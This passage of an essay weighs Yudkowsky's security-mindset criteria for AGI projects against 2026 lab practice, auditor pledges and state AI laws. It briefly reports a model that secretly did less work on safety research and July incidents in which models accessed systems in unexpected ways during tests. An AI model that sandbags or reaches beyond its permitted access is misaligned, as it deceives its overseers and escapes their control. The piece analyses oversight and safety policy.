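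| Chance of success before advice | Chance after the odds improve fivefold |
|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% |
| 1% | 4.8% |
| 15% | 47% |
| 90% | 98% |

Advice therefore helps projects most when they are already fairly competent. Topaz would need about nine fivefold improvements to have a better than even chance of success.

The arithmetic is right, but the starting figure is invented and implies far too much confidence. One reader asked whether Coral could make a million such predictions and be wrong only once. The reasoning that Ord and his colleagues applied to physics applies here too. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Coral has misjudged Topaz, and that if she has, his company has a 10% chance of success. His overall chance is then at least 0.1%, a thousand times her estimate. If she has misjudged him, advice would raise the 10% to 36%, which adds about 0.26 percentage points to his overall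 chance, more than 600 times the gain on Coral's figures. For a project that could do great harm, even this small gain would be well worth an afternoon of her time.

Some companies learned about security late. PayPal did not know at first that fraud would be a serious problem, but it later succeeded largely because it was good at fighting fraud. A reader described a medical equipment maker that promoted one of its developers to head of security. He attended training courses and hackers' conferences, and after some years he could judge consultants' work and hire real specialists. This is direct evidence against the claim that outsiders cannot recognise expertise, though it rests on one anonymous account.

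Both companies had time to learn slowly. PayPal lost money to many separate frauds, which it could see and count, and none of them was fatal. Yudkowsky is writing about projects that may not survive their first serious failure, so PayPal is a weak counterexample to his argument. Its history does refute the stronger idea that a company must start with a security mindset or never develop one.

His claim about founders has mixed historical support. Bill Gates could stop most work on Windows for two months because of his authority as a founder of Microsoft. But the officials who can keep an American submarine in port get that power from the Navy's rules.

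### Six criteria for an adequate project

Yudkowsky's 2017 document sets out what he would want from an organisation that builds AGI. For each of six criteria, Yudkowsky describes several levels, from token efforts upwards. The level that he calls adequate is demanding:

| Criterion | What counts as adequate |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge, including the board, understands that alignment is difficult and dangerous |
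| Closure of research | All staff agree to keep dangerous findings secret, and only those who need them see them |
| Operational security | Even a major government could not quietly steal the code without an unusual effort |
| Commitment to the common good | Leaders are explicitly committed to humanity's long-term interests, and put avoiding harm first |
| Alignment mindset | The technical lead can invent deep safety measures and has practically unlimited influence, and staff write down the project's assumptions and keep checking them |
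| Resources | The project is two years ahead of everyone else |

He considered the alignment mindset the hardest to obtain, because he knew of no instructions that an organisation lacking it could follow to improve. In 2017 he thought that neither OpenAI nor DeepMind had made much progress towards it. He advised anyone starting from nothing to talk to a brilliant computer security researcher before talking to a brilliant machine-learning researcher.

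The list is useful because it separates things that people often confuse. A company can have excellent security without knowing whether its model is safe. But the criteria also conflict with each other. Hurrying makes it easier to gain a two-year lead, and strict secrecy excludes the outsiders best placed to find mistakes.

A more serious problem is that nobody can check the central criterion independently. Yudkowsky wrote that an adequate project would essentially have to trust him or his colleague Nate Soares, and he counted only one other person, the researcher Paul Christiano, as working at the necessary depth. He may have been right, but a test that only its author can apply is not much use to a board or a regulator. His own career also suggests that people can learn a security mindset, since one critic recalled that his institute began as an attempt to build self-improving AI without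 regard for safety.

### Evidence that the habit exists

By 2026 the leading companies were doing several things that a company without a security mindset probably wouldn't do. Anthropic had paid outsiders to spend thousands of hours attacking its filters. It also withheld its Mythos model from public use because of safety concerns, as Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Such a delay costs money while rivals are selling. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research read unedited records of its agents' misbehaviour.

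Governments also test models. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In the framework study, ten of the twelve companies did score 50% or more for defining how they decide whether to develop or release a model.

Spelda and Stritecky argue that companies use alignment training and red teams partly to make the public comfortable with systems that nobody can guarantee. This is probably true of some announcements, but a company that wanted only to reassure people would not have reported, as OpenAI did, that its best model secretly did less work on safety research, or admitted, as Anthropic did, that its first explanation of its incidents was too generous.

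These companies therefore have the habit, but they apply it unevenly. Their staff are most suspicious of people who might misuse a released model, and before July 2026 they had paid much less attention to what a model could do to outsiders during a test. The leading companies have probably reached the level Yudkowsky calls "improving" on his scale, where leaders have ordinary paranoia about AI, expect alignment to take some extra effort, and know that some uses of the first AGI would be more dangerous than others.

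### Auditors, state laws and a public letter

In December 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to dates for the safety commitments they had made to the White House in September (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

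The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. That wording describes the July incidents well, so the policy responds to the last failure, as safety rules often do.

The pledges are voluntary and, as Stan notes, set no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor whom a company hires and can replace is also far less independent than the technical authority that the Columbia investigators wanted. Much will depend on what the auditors are allowed to examine. In the framework that Stelling and colleagues graded, Anthropic promised outside reviews of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether the procedures worked. NASA's engineers followed their procedures for years while the O-rings burned.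 Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, had called in January for rigorous outside assessment of companies' safety and security practices. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have relevant experience but also stand to gain from such assessments.

State laws have more force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law may also encourage companies to promise less so that they have less to violate. Many frameworks already rely on phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according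 to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes further and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Companies will find these audits harder to postpone than voluntary ones.

Public criticism has concentrated on Anthropic, the company with the best score. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

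The signatures show what people think of Anthropic rather than how its staff work, but the organisers also cited a verifiable fact, that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues had graded the previous version of its framework, which promised to pause training if safeguards fell short. That promise helped the framework earn one of the four highest marks on that criterion, though the mark was only 50% and no longer applies to Anthropic's current policy.
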